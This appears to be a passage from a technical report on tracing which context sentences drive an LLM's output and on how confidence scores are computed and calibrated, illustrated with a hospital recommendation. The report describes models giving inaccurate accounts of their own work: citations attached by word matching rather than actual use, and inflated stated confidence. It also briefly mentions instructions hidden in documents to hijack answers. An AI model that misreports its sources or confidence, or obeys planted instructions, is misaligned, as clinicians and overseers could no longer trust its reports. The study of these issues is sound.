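In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of the supplied documents, if any, that led a model to write a given statement. Their method scores only sentences in those documents and leaves the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which suits a screen with highlighted documents.

The software tosses a coin for every sentence and deletes the ones that come up tails. It gives the model the shortened documents and computes how probable the original answer would have been, without generating a new one. After at least 32 such runs it fits a linear surrogate model that predicts this probability from the list of sentences present. If *p* is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 when sentence *i* is present and 0 when it isn't, the surrogate is

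log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero.

Suppose the hospital assistant gives its recommendation straight away, without any steps, and that only two of the forty sentences and laboratory values in the record affect it. The runs might then look like this:

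| Findings still in the record | Probability of the recommendation | Log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss and haemoglobin | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Weight loss only | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Haemoglobin only | 0.17 | −1.6 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The penalty shrinks the values slightly, but otherwise the weight-loss sentence gets 3.0, the haemoglobin value gets 1.4, and the other 38 items get zero. The table also shows why the surrogate predicts log-odds. Deleting the weight-loss sentence lowers the probability by 0.63 when the haemoglobin value is present and by 0.45 when it isn't, so no single number describes its effect on probability. The log-odds fall by 3.0 in both cases. These invented figures fit a sum exactly. Real ones won't, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a close fit in many cases.

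Thirty-two runs are enough to fit forty weights, although that would normally be too few, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences in the documents. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but they can happen in parallel, and the same runs work for every statement in the answer. A product could therefore wait to do them until the doctor asks where something came from.

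ContextCite is much like LIME, except that it weights all altered copies equally. A score therefore measures a sentence's average effect in records with about half their contents removed, which may differ from its effect in the complete record.

Two features of ordinary letters can make the method unreliable. The first is duplication, which also affects leave-one-out. If the letter says "she is anaemic" and the blood results show it too, the probability may drop only when both are missing, which a plain sum can't represent. The second is that sentences depend on each other, so deleting one can change the meaning of another. If a letter about a woman contains "Her mother had bowel cancer. She died at 58", deleting the first sentence makes it seem that the patient died. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few runs out of the fitting and checking whether the surrogate predicts them.

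### Two tests of the scores

The top-*k* log-probability drop measures how much less likely the answer becomes without the *k* highest-scoring sentences:

log P(answer | full record) − log P(answer | record without the top *k*)

In the table, for *k* = 1, a method that ranks weight loss first gets a drop of log(0.80 / 0.17), or about 1.6, compared with 0.5 for a method that ranks haemoglobin first.

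The linear datamodeling score evaluates the whole list of sentences, not just the top. The tester deletes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and checks whether these sums rank the shortened records in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. A value of 1 means the order is identical. The weights of 3.0 and 1.4 give a value of 1 on the table's four rows, and swapping them lowers it to 0.8.

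Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on answers about Wikipedia articles, answers that combine several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. With only 32 runs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and a simple measure of similar wording. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with one language model but did badly with the other. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the comparison with other methods and found linear datamodeling scores for ContextCite of 0.87 to 0.97 on the same three tasks with Llama 3 8B. They also point out that each test favours methods that work the way the test does. ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions, which is what the linear datamodeling score measures, while approximations of leave-one-out tend to do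 well when the test removes one passage.

### Influence that passes through earlier steps

ContextCite can miss the most important sentence in the letter if the assistant reasons before it recommends. When it scores the recommendation in step 5, the software keeps steps 1 to 4 as the model wrote them. Deleting the letter's sentence about weight loss then has little effect, because the patient's 8 kg loss is still stated in step 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with an answer that gives a man's birth year and then his age, which the document supports only through the birth year. Scoring the whole answer at once avoids this, but a sentence can then get a high score because the model repeated it in a step that had no bearing on the recommendation.

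Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence through the steps with a method called CAGE. An ordinary scoring method first scores each generated sentence against everything before it, including the earlier steps. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. If A(t, i) is the resulting link from sentence *i* to a later sentence *t*, the total influence of a document sentence *p* on *t* is

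Y(t, p) = A(t, p) + Σᵢ A(t, i) × Y(i, p)

where the sum runs over the generated sentences before *t*. Suppose the recommendation draws 0.1 directly from the letter's sentence about weight loss, 0.5 from step 1 and 0.4 from step 2. If step 1 rests entirely on that sentence and step 2 entirely on the haemoglobin value, CAGE gives weight loss 0.6 and haemoglobin 0.4. Counting only the direct links would give 0.1 and zero.

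Walker and Ewetz tested this on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models solved school maths problems with dummy sentences mixed in, and the researchers measured the proportion of original sentences that received a roughly equal share of the score. CAGE raised this proportion by 40% on average over the same scoring methods without the graph. But the proportion ranged from 0.15 to 0.64 across models and scoring methods, so even in the best case more than a third of the original sentences got too much or too little. The dummy sentences all read "Unrelated sentence.", which is much easier to ignore than an irrelevant paragraph in a referral letter. In deletion tests, CAGE did better in every comparison, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

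Setting negative scores to zero is a serious drawback in medicine. If the letter mentions a normal colonoscopy last year and this made the recommendation less likely, the graph leaves the colonoscopy out. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but the influences then cancelled each other out or grew out of control as they passed from step to step.

Building the graph also requires scores for every generated sentence, so the computation required grows with the length of the reasoning. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence in a similar way through conversations in which an AI agent takes many turns. Each call takes 64 passes of the model over the conversation when ContextCite produces the scores, compared with one pass when the scores are based on attention.

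### Fewer runs for long prompts

Leave-one-out needs one run for every passage, so a prompt with 1,000 passages takes 1,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number need not depend on the length of the prompt. Under an assumption about the model, their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out effect to within an error ε, with a number of runs proportional to

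√( log(1/ε) ) / ε

They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm gives each passage an adjustable weight, so it can reduce the passage's influence gradually instead of only including or removing it. Lowering the weight reduces the passage's influence wherever the model applies attention. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, shows how the output responds to a small change in each weight, for all passages at once. Because the response may curve as a weight falls to zero, the algorithm also measures the curvature along random combinations of weights and uses these "sketches" to estimate each passage's share of it. For the few passages whose estimates look least reliable, it computes the effect exactly. The method assumes that the higher-order terms describing the curvature shrink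 quickly, a property called stability.

There is little evidence so far that language models satisfy this assumption. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a single prompt with twelve short passages, using a model with one billion parameters. The first four orders of bending shrank, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier kind of sketch. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that computing all twelve effects directly may be faster. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 215 before the constant factor, so any saving would probably begin with prompts of several hundred parts. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model may not have. Like leave-one-out, it handles duplicate passages poorly.

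### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage also changes little if the model learned its content in training. Suppose the hospital adds a guideline to the prompt that calls for urgent investigation of weight loss with anaemia at this age. The guideline fully supports the recommendation, but the model would probably have recommended the scan without it, so the guideline's score will be close to zero. This problem should affect reference material far more than patient records, because the patient's own weight loss was not in the training data.

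Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately by further training three language models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They compared influence scores from four methods before and after the training. The passage rankings changed a great deal, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Scores fell for the three methods, including ContextCite, that measure how the answer's probability changes when text is removed. They hardly changed for the fourth, which uses the model's internal representations.

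The researchers then mixed passages from the training documents with passages the models had never seen, and tried to tell the two apart by their scores. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the changed rankings, because none of the four methods was built for that task and the researchers had to devise the rule for turning scores into labels.

A passage can get a low score because the model already knows its content. Trinh and colleagues consider such scores mistaken, because they count a passage as contributing if the knowledge in it helps to produce the right answer, wherever the model got that knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who noticed these low scores earlier, consider them unintuitive but consistent with what ContextCite measures. Their view seems better for judging faithfulness, because a guideline didn't produce a sentence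 that the model would have written without it. However, a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it, so software that hides low-scoring passages could hide the guideline that a doctor needs to check the recommendation. Neither of the two standard tests can reveal this problem, because both rely on removing text.

### Retrieved, cited or influential

The list under a heading such as "Sources" on a decision-support screen may contain every passage that a search component retrieved and placed in the prompt, the citations that the model wrote, or the passages that a method like ContextCite found to have influenced the text.

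If the hospital's search component retrieves the letter, the blood results, an old discharge summary and two guidelines, a list of retrieved passages includes all five, even if the model's answer depended only on the letter. The list still helps a doctor check what the assistant was given, for instance whether last month's scan report was missing.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains several ways that systems produce written citations. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt.) Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it, so their citations can't describe what produced the answer. Other systems have the model write the citations along with the answer. These citations may reflect what the model used, but nothing guarantees that they do.

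Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The text on the screen would be the same whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from its training and then attached the first document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation.

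A correct citation helps the doctor check a claim about the patient even if the model never used the document, but it doesn't help explain why the model went wrong. If the assistant misreads the sentence about a friend's cancer as a family history, a search for supporting passages finds nothing, because the letter contains no family history. Measuring influence should find the misread sentence. In another test of this kind, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

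### Citations that follow the wording

To find out whether models attach citations by superficial matching, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, from the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages include only cases where the phrase also appeared in the new answer.

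*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model. In one example, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

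They also checked how often the model cites the same passage when nothing has been planted in it, a control that the original test lacked. This control matters a great deal for passages already cited for something else. If any citation of the passage counts, the planted phrase seems to succeed 79% to 90% of the time, but the model cites these passages 100% of the time without the phrase, because the researchers selected them for being cited. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted statement itself, which should avoid the worst of this problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

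When the planted words were in relevant passages that the model did not cite, it followed them in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages. Three search agents built from the same model, which their developers had rewarded for correct answers, did about as badly. Those rewards evidently did not improve the agents' citations. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more.

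Both papers go too far in treating such rates as the share of citations that are unfaithful. In the Ledger example, the model may well have cited faithfully at first and changed the citation only because of the bait. A citation that doesn't change may also still be a post-rationalisation. The tests show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but they don't measure how many citations in everyday use name a document the model didn't use.

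In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found similar evidence inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this affected the model's likelihood of beginning a citation. Changing the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, which suggests that the model cites partly because a name in the question also occurs in the document. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts, so the process that triggers a citation may run alongside the one that produces the answer rather than follow from it. The documents were single sentences written to one pattern, so the findings may not apply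 to a ten-page record.

Checking whether the most influential sentences support an answer can still help catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked it whether they supported that answer. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones substantially better than having the model check its answers against all the documents.

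## How plausibility scores are computed

At least seven procedures could produce the 0.8 beside the hospital's recommendation, and the score would look the same on the screen whichever one the developer had chosen.

| Procedure | What it works from | What "0.8" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Token or class probability | One run of the model | The model put 80% of its probability on "urgent" |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply to a request for a rating | The model wrote "8 out of 10" |
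| Agreement | Repeated answers to the same prompt | 16 of 20 answers recommended an urgent scan |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers, grouped by meaning | The answers were fairly spread out (a high number is a bad sign) |
| Separate rater | The answer, with a rubric or labelled examples | Another model gave the answer 4 out of 5 |
| Conformal prediction | Past cases with known answers | Lists made this way contain the right option about 80% of the time |
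| Dempster–Shafer plausibility | Weights of evidence | Only 0.2 of the evidence counts against an urgent scan |

### The model's own probabilities

A classifier with a fixed list of options computes a raw number for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With logits of 3.0 for an urgent scan, 1.4 for a routine scan and 0.0 for no scan, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. These probabilities cover only the listed options, so if the patient needs a colonoscopy and the list doesn't include one, the model still divides all its probability among three wrong answers.

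A language model performs the same calculation over its whole vocabulary at every token, and somebody has to combine the results into one score. Suppose the recommendation is five tokens long, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product, the probability of the whole text, is 0.31. Their average is 0.80, and that is the score that *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses:

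c = (1/T) × Σₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each extra token makes the product of token probabilities smaller, which penalises long answers. Averaging removes this penalty, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that such length corrections have little theoretical justification.

Neither version separates doubt about the patient from doubt about the wording. The 0.6 may only mean that "immediate" was nearly as likely as "urgent". An early mistake can also produce a high score. If the model had misread a normal haemoglobin value as anaemia in step 2, "urgent" could still get a probability of 0.99 because it follows naturally from that mistake.

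### A number the model writes

Developers who can't see the model's probabilities can ask it to rate its confidence in an answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used a prompt that defined 0 as no belief in the answer and 10 as full confidence, then divided the reply by 10. Others ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".

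When these scores fail, it is usually because they bunch near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models and found that the smaller ones without instruction training often wrote values around 8 or 10 for everything. With such scores, a user can't tell a safe recommendation from a doubtful one. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Comments expressing an attitude towards the model raised its stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's own probabilities.

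Models also give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared how models rated answers placed in their own turn of the conversation and answers placed in the user's turn. All the models tested were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, and their confidence then matched their accuracy less well. To correct this, the paper proposes presenting the answer as if the user had written it.

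A hybrid method, P(True), prompts the model to label an answer true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. In the version Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt also lists several alternative answers the model produced.

### Where the stated number comes from

A score that a model writes might reflect an internal signal of uncertainty, or it might just be a number that typically follows an answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the internal signal exists but that the written score conveys it badly.

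*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, rates its confidence in an answer it has just given, mainly on trivia questions. Much of the relevant information was at the line break directly after the answer, where the model has not yet processed the request for a rating. When the researchers copied the internal state at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence cases did not lower it.

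The researchers also blocked the connections that let the model use earlier text when writing the rating. Blocking access to the question and the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21%. The model seems to assess the answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

That assessment is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities jointly explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork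 and 1 is perfect.

Other models show a similarly loose connection. Zhang and colleagues found an average case-by-case correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer. Bunching accounts for part of this, because scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 in four models. In those models, each measure helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, so the stated number probably has some connection to the model's internal state.

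Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for a sharper separation between a model's accuracy and its stated confidence. They trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict both from the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, measuring accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at a question that were correct. The probes could predict both, but they used nearly unrelated directions in the network's internal space, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Another method of finding the directions gave a similarity of 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

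The near-zero figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two probes can point in unrelated directions and still give correlated readings if the internal features they use tend to vary together. The drop to −0.63 is more worrying for decision support, since a typical assistant writes its recommendation and its confidence in one reply.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced some of the inflation to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push the rating up. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly but confidently, and replaced the wrong answer with the right one before asking for a rating. They concentrated on cases where this lowered the model's confidence, so that it rated the right answer below its own wrong one. On one set of questions, replacing the output of ten of these components in a Llama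 model with an average value cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.57 to 0.02. However, a model that gave every question the same suitably low rating would also have a tiny gap, so this result alone doesn't show that the corrected ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

Probes can do that better than the model's stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), they beat stated confidence in all three subject areas and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logic questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the general pattern as a "readout failure". A developer with access to the network could therefore display a better score than the one the model writes.

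### Agreement among repeated answers

Since the software picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce different recommendations. Suppose the hospital runs the patient's case 20 times and gets 14 recommendations for an urgent scan, 4 for a routine scan and 2 for no scan. The agreement score is 14/20, or 0.70.

Entropy describes the whole spread, not only the share of the commonest answer:

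H = −Σ p × ln p = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if all 20 answers agree and about 3.0 if they all differ. A screen that showed the raw entropy would display 0.80 for this patient, and a doctor would very likely mistake this measure of disagreement for confidence.

Developers can rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1, but they have to choose what to divide by. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, divides by the logarithm of the number of answers. For the 20 answers, whose entropy is 0.80, that gives 0.80 / 3.0, or 0.27, and subtracting this from 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. Dividing the same entropy by the logarithm of 3, the number of possible recommendations, gives a confidence of 0.27.

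Chance also affects the result. With 20 answers, an agreement of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, so another 20 could easily include 12 or 16 that say urgent. Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens, matters too. At a temperature close to zero, nearly every run gives the same answer, so the agreement approaches 1.0 even when the case is doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues therefore drew the answers for their score at a temperature of 1, and a separate answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt.

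Counting is harder when the answers are free text. "Arrange an urgent CT" and "This patient needs an urgent CT scan" recommend the same thing, but a program that compares strings counts them as different. Twenty such rewordings would have the maximum entropy of 3.0 despite complete agreement. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, solves this by grouping answers according to meaning. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, and if so they go in the same group. The software adds up the probabilities of the texts *s* in each group *c*, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups:

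P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over all *s* in *c*

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x), summed over all groups

If the probabilities aren't available, each group's share of the answers can stand in for them, as in the 14, 4 and 2 above. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Tests of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The software can still group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none.

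Longer texts need an extra step because two accurate summaries of a patient may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. A claim scored badly if those answers disagreed with each other or with the claim.

All these methods fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the clinic's name on the letter leads the assistant to recommend an urgent scan that the patient doesn't need. If all 20 answers say urgent, agreement is 1.0 and entropy is zero, so a wrong recommendation gets the best possible scores. Farquhar and colleagues' method looks for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run may well give a different one. They say it isn't meant for errors that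 a model makes consistently.

Consistent errors may be common. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied seven sets of tasks, including answering questions about finance and reading handwritten cheques. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong had answers that all fell into one group. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, much worse than in the original tests, which used older models and withheld the source passages.

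Some of this failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers using a numerical measure of similarity with a cut-off, and this method scored 0.49 with GPT-5.4 on their financial summaries. A method that used the same similarities without a cut-off scored 0.75, so the grouping had hidden variation among the answers. Removing the cut-off barely helped on two other sets. A score based on token probabilities did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets with GPT-5.4. But among wrong answers that all fell into one group, 21% to 56% looked more certain by that score than the typical right answer.

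### A second model as rater

A separate model can score the answer after it is finished, for example a classifier trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was correct. The classifier performed worse when the new questions differed from the training questions. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token probabilities and the spread of meanings, and it was the best method in nearly half of their comparisons. But no method was best in all of them, and most of the leads were too small to be conclusive. A hospital would need its own marked cases to train such a classifier, and would have to check it again whenever the model being scored or the kind of patient changed.

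The other way is to give a general language model a rubric and ask for a grade. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while searching large document collections for findings nobody has asked about. It proposes hypotheses and grades them for impact, relevance and difference from earlier ones. One AI agent investigates the best hypothesis, and a second checks the finding against the same data and scores how well the evidence supports it. If the score is too low, the first agent gets the feedback and tries again. Another module then grades the finished report for quality and reliability, and users see those grades. None of these numbers is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The repeated attempts also favour findings that satisfy this checker, including any that pass because of flaws it misses.

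Reading an argument about an answer can change how plausible a rater finds it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people and 17 language models to rate answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some raters also saw a short argument for or against the answer, written by GPT-4o, which added no new evidence. Arguments against an answer lowered people's average rating by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other. Arguments for wrong answers raised people's ratings by nearly half a point and the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0. Arguments for right answers, however, lowered people's ratings, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

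The hospital assistant's five steps are also a one-sided argument. A rater that reads them together with the recommendation will probably give a higher grade than one that sees only the patient's record and the recommendation.

Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how grading each document with a single score failed. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, built Policy Atlas to help policymakers find out which interventions work. At first, a language model used a rubric to give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and the model handled the variety of documents poorly, as they ranged from systematic reviews to policy reports. Users often couldn't tell how the tool had produced a rating, so they had no good way to challenge it.

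Nesta replaced the overall judgement with a classification and fixed rules. A language model now reads the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category of evidence. Each category has a base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review. Rules then adjust that score, for example by lowering it for a causal study with a small sample. Users see the category and the model's reason for choosing it. A category is far easier for them to dispute than a star rating.

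The new score is easier to check but cruder. It reflects how strong a type of study usually is, so a careless systematic review can outrank an excellent trial. The best model chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 human-labelled documents. The tool filters out classifications with low confidence scores, but the language model generates those scores too.

### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction returns a list of answers instead of scoring a single one. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 80% of the time, and collects past cases with known right answers. For each case, the software computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a large value means the model did badly. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases. With 99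 cases, that is the 80th value.

If this value is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. With the earlier probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, the doctor would see "urgent scan or routine scan". The 80% target is the share of such lists that should contain the right answer among patients like the past ones. It isn't the chance that an urgent scan is right, and it would still be 80% if the list had only one entry.

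The typical failure is a list too long to be useful. A poor model often gives the right answer a low probability, which lowers the cut-off until the list includes nearly everything. With free text, there is also no fixed set of options to choose from, so the developer has to generate candidate answers first, and the right one may not be among them.

### Plausibility as a technical term

In Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, "plausibility" has an exact meaning that differs from probability. The theory distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of possibilities. If evidence doesn't distinguish between two options, its mass goes to the pair as a whole.

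Suppose the choice is between an urgent and a routine scan, and the evidence puts a mass of 0.5 on urgent, 0.2 on routine and 0.3 on "either". Belief in an option is the mass that supports it specifically. Plausibility is all the mass that doesn't rule it out:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that overlap with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

| Option | Belief | Plausibility |
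|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Routine | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

Plausibility scores for competing options don't have to add up to 1. An urgent scan can have a plausibility of 0.8 while a routine one has 0.5, whereas a probability of 0.8 for the urgent scan would leave 0.2 for the routine one. The plausibility of 0.8 means only that evidence with a weight of 0.2 counts against an urgent scan. A doctor who takes it for a probability will overestimate the case for urgency, because 0.3 of the 0.8 comes from evidence that supports a routine scan just as well.

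In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) explains the difference between belief, plausibility and probability with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. A natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of seen sides that have a star.

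The masses often come from judgements about how reliable each source is. Imagine that one laboratory test points to an urgent scan and is reliable with probability 0.625, while an older report points to a routine scan and is reliable with probability 0.4. An unreliable source tells the doctor nothing. Both can't be reliable, since they contradict each other, so Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards that case (0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25) and rescales the rest:

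- urgent: 0.625 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.5
- routine: 0.375 × 0.4 / 0.75 = 0.2
- either: 0.375 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.3

Discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. In an example that goes back to Lotfi Zadeh in 1979, one doctor assigns 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. The rule gives meningitis a weight of 1 because it is the only diagnosis the doctors have in common, even though both considered it very unlikely. Lohn also warns that after conflicting sources are combined, belief and plausibility are not always valid lower and upper limits on a probability.

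With no evidence, all the mass goes to "either". Each scan then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.0, so a screen that showed only plausibility would show the maximum score for both scans when a patient's record is empty.

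## What a plausibility score means and how it is tested

If a score is supposed to be a probability, a hospital can test it against past cases. It decides what counts as a right recommendation (for example, the scan found disease, or a specialist ordered the same scan), then counts how often the recommendations at each score were right. The score is well calibrated if, for example, recommendations scored 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. The definition of "right" matters because a score that is well calibrated against specialists' opinions can be poorly calibrated against scan results. Entropy, star ratings and Dempster–Shafer plausibility aren't estimates of how often recommendations are right, so the hospital can only check whether they separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

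### A hundred scored cases

Suppose the hospital checks 100 recommendations and gets these results:

| Score shown | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 31 | 62% | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and share right, weighted by the number of cases. With N cases sorted into bins *b* of similar scores, n_b of them in each bin, it is

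ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | mean score in *b* − share right in *b* |

which here is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A correct recommendation with a plausibility score of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum, and an incorrect one with the same score adds 0.64. The average over the 100 cases is 0.256, where zero is perfect. These scores are therefore slightly worse than showing 0.5 every time, which would give the user no information and average 0.25.

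AUROC measures discrimination, the tendency of right answers to score higher than wrong ones. Here the AUROC is 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that random scores would give, because the recommendations scored 0.8 were right only four percentage points more often than the others.

A clinician who sees the next 0.8 should therefore infer a chance of about 62% that the recommendation is right, provided the patient resembles those in the check. With only 50 cases, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 48% to 74%, a range that includes the 58% found for the lower score, so the clinician has no good reason to treat a score of 0.8 differently from one of 0.6. The table is more useful to a clinician than the ECE, which would not have shown this because its value of 0.10 averages a large gap at one score with a tiny gap at the other.

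### Passing one test and failing another

Sixty of the 100 recommendations were right, so the hospital could bring the ECE to zero by showing 0.6 for every patient. The Brier score would also improve, from 0.256 to 0.24, although the display would no longer distinguish between patients. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of constant score to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination.

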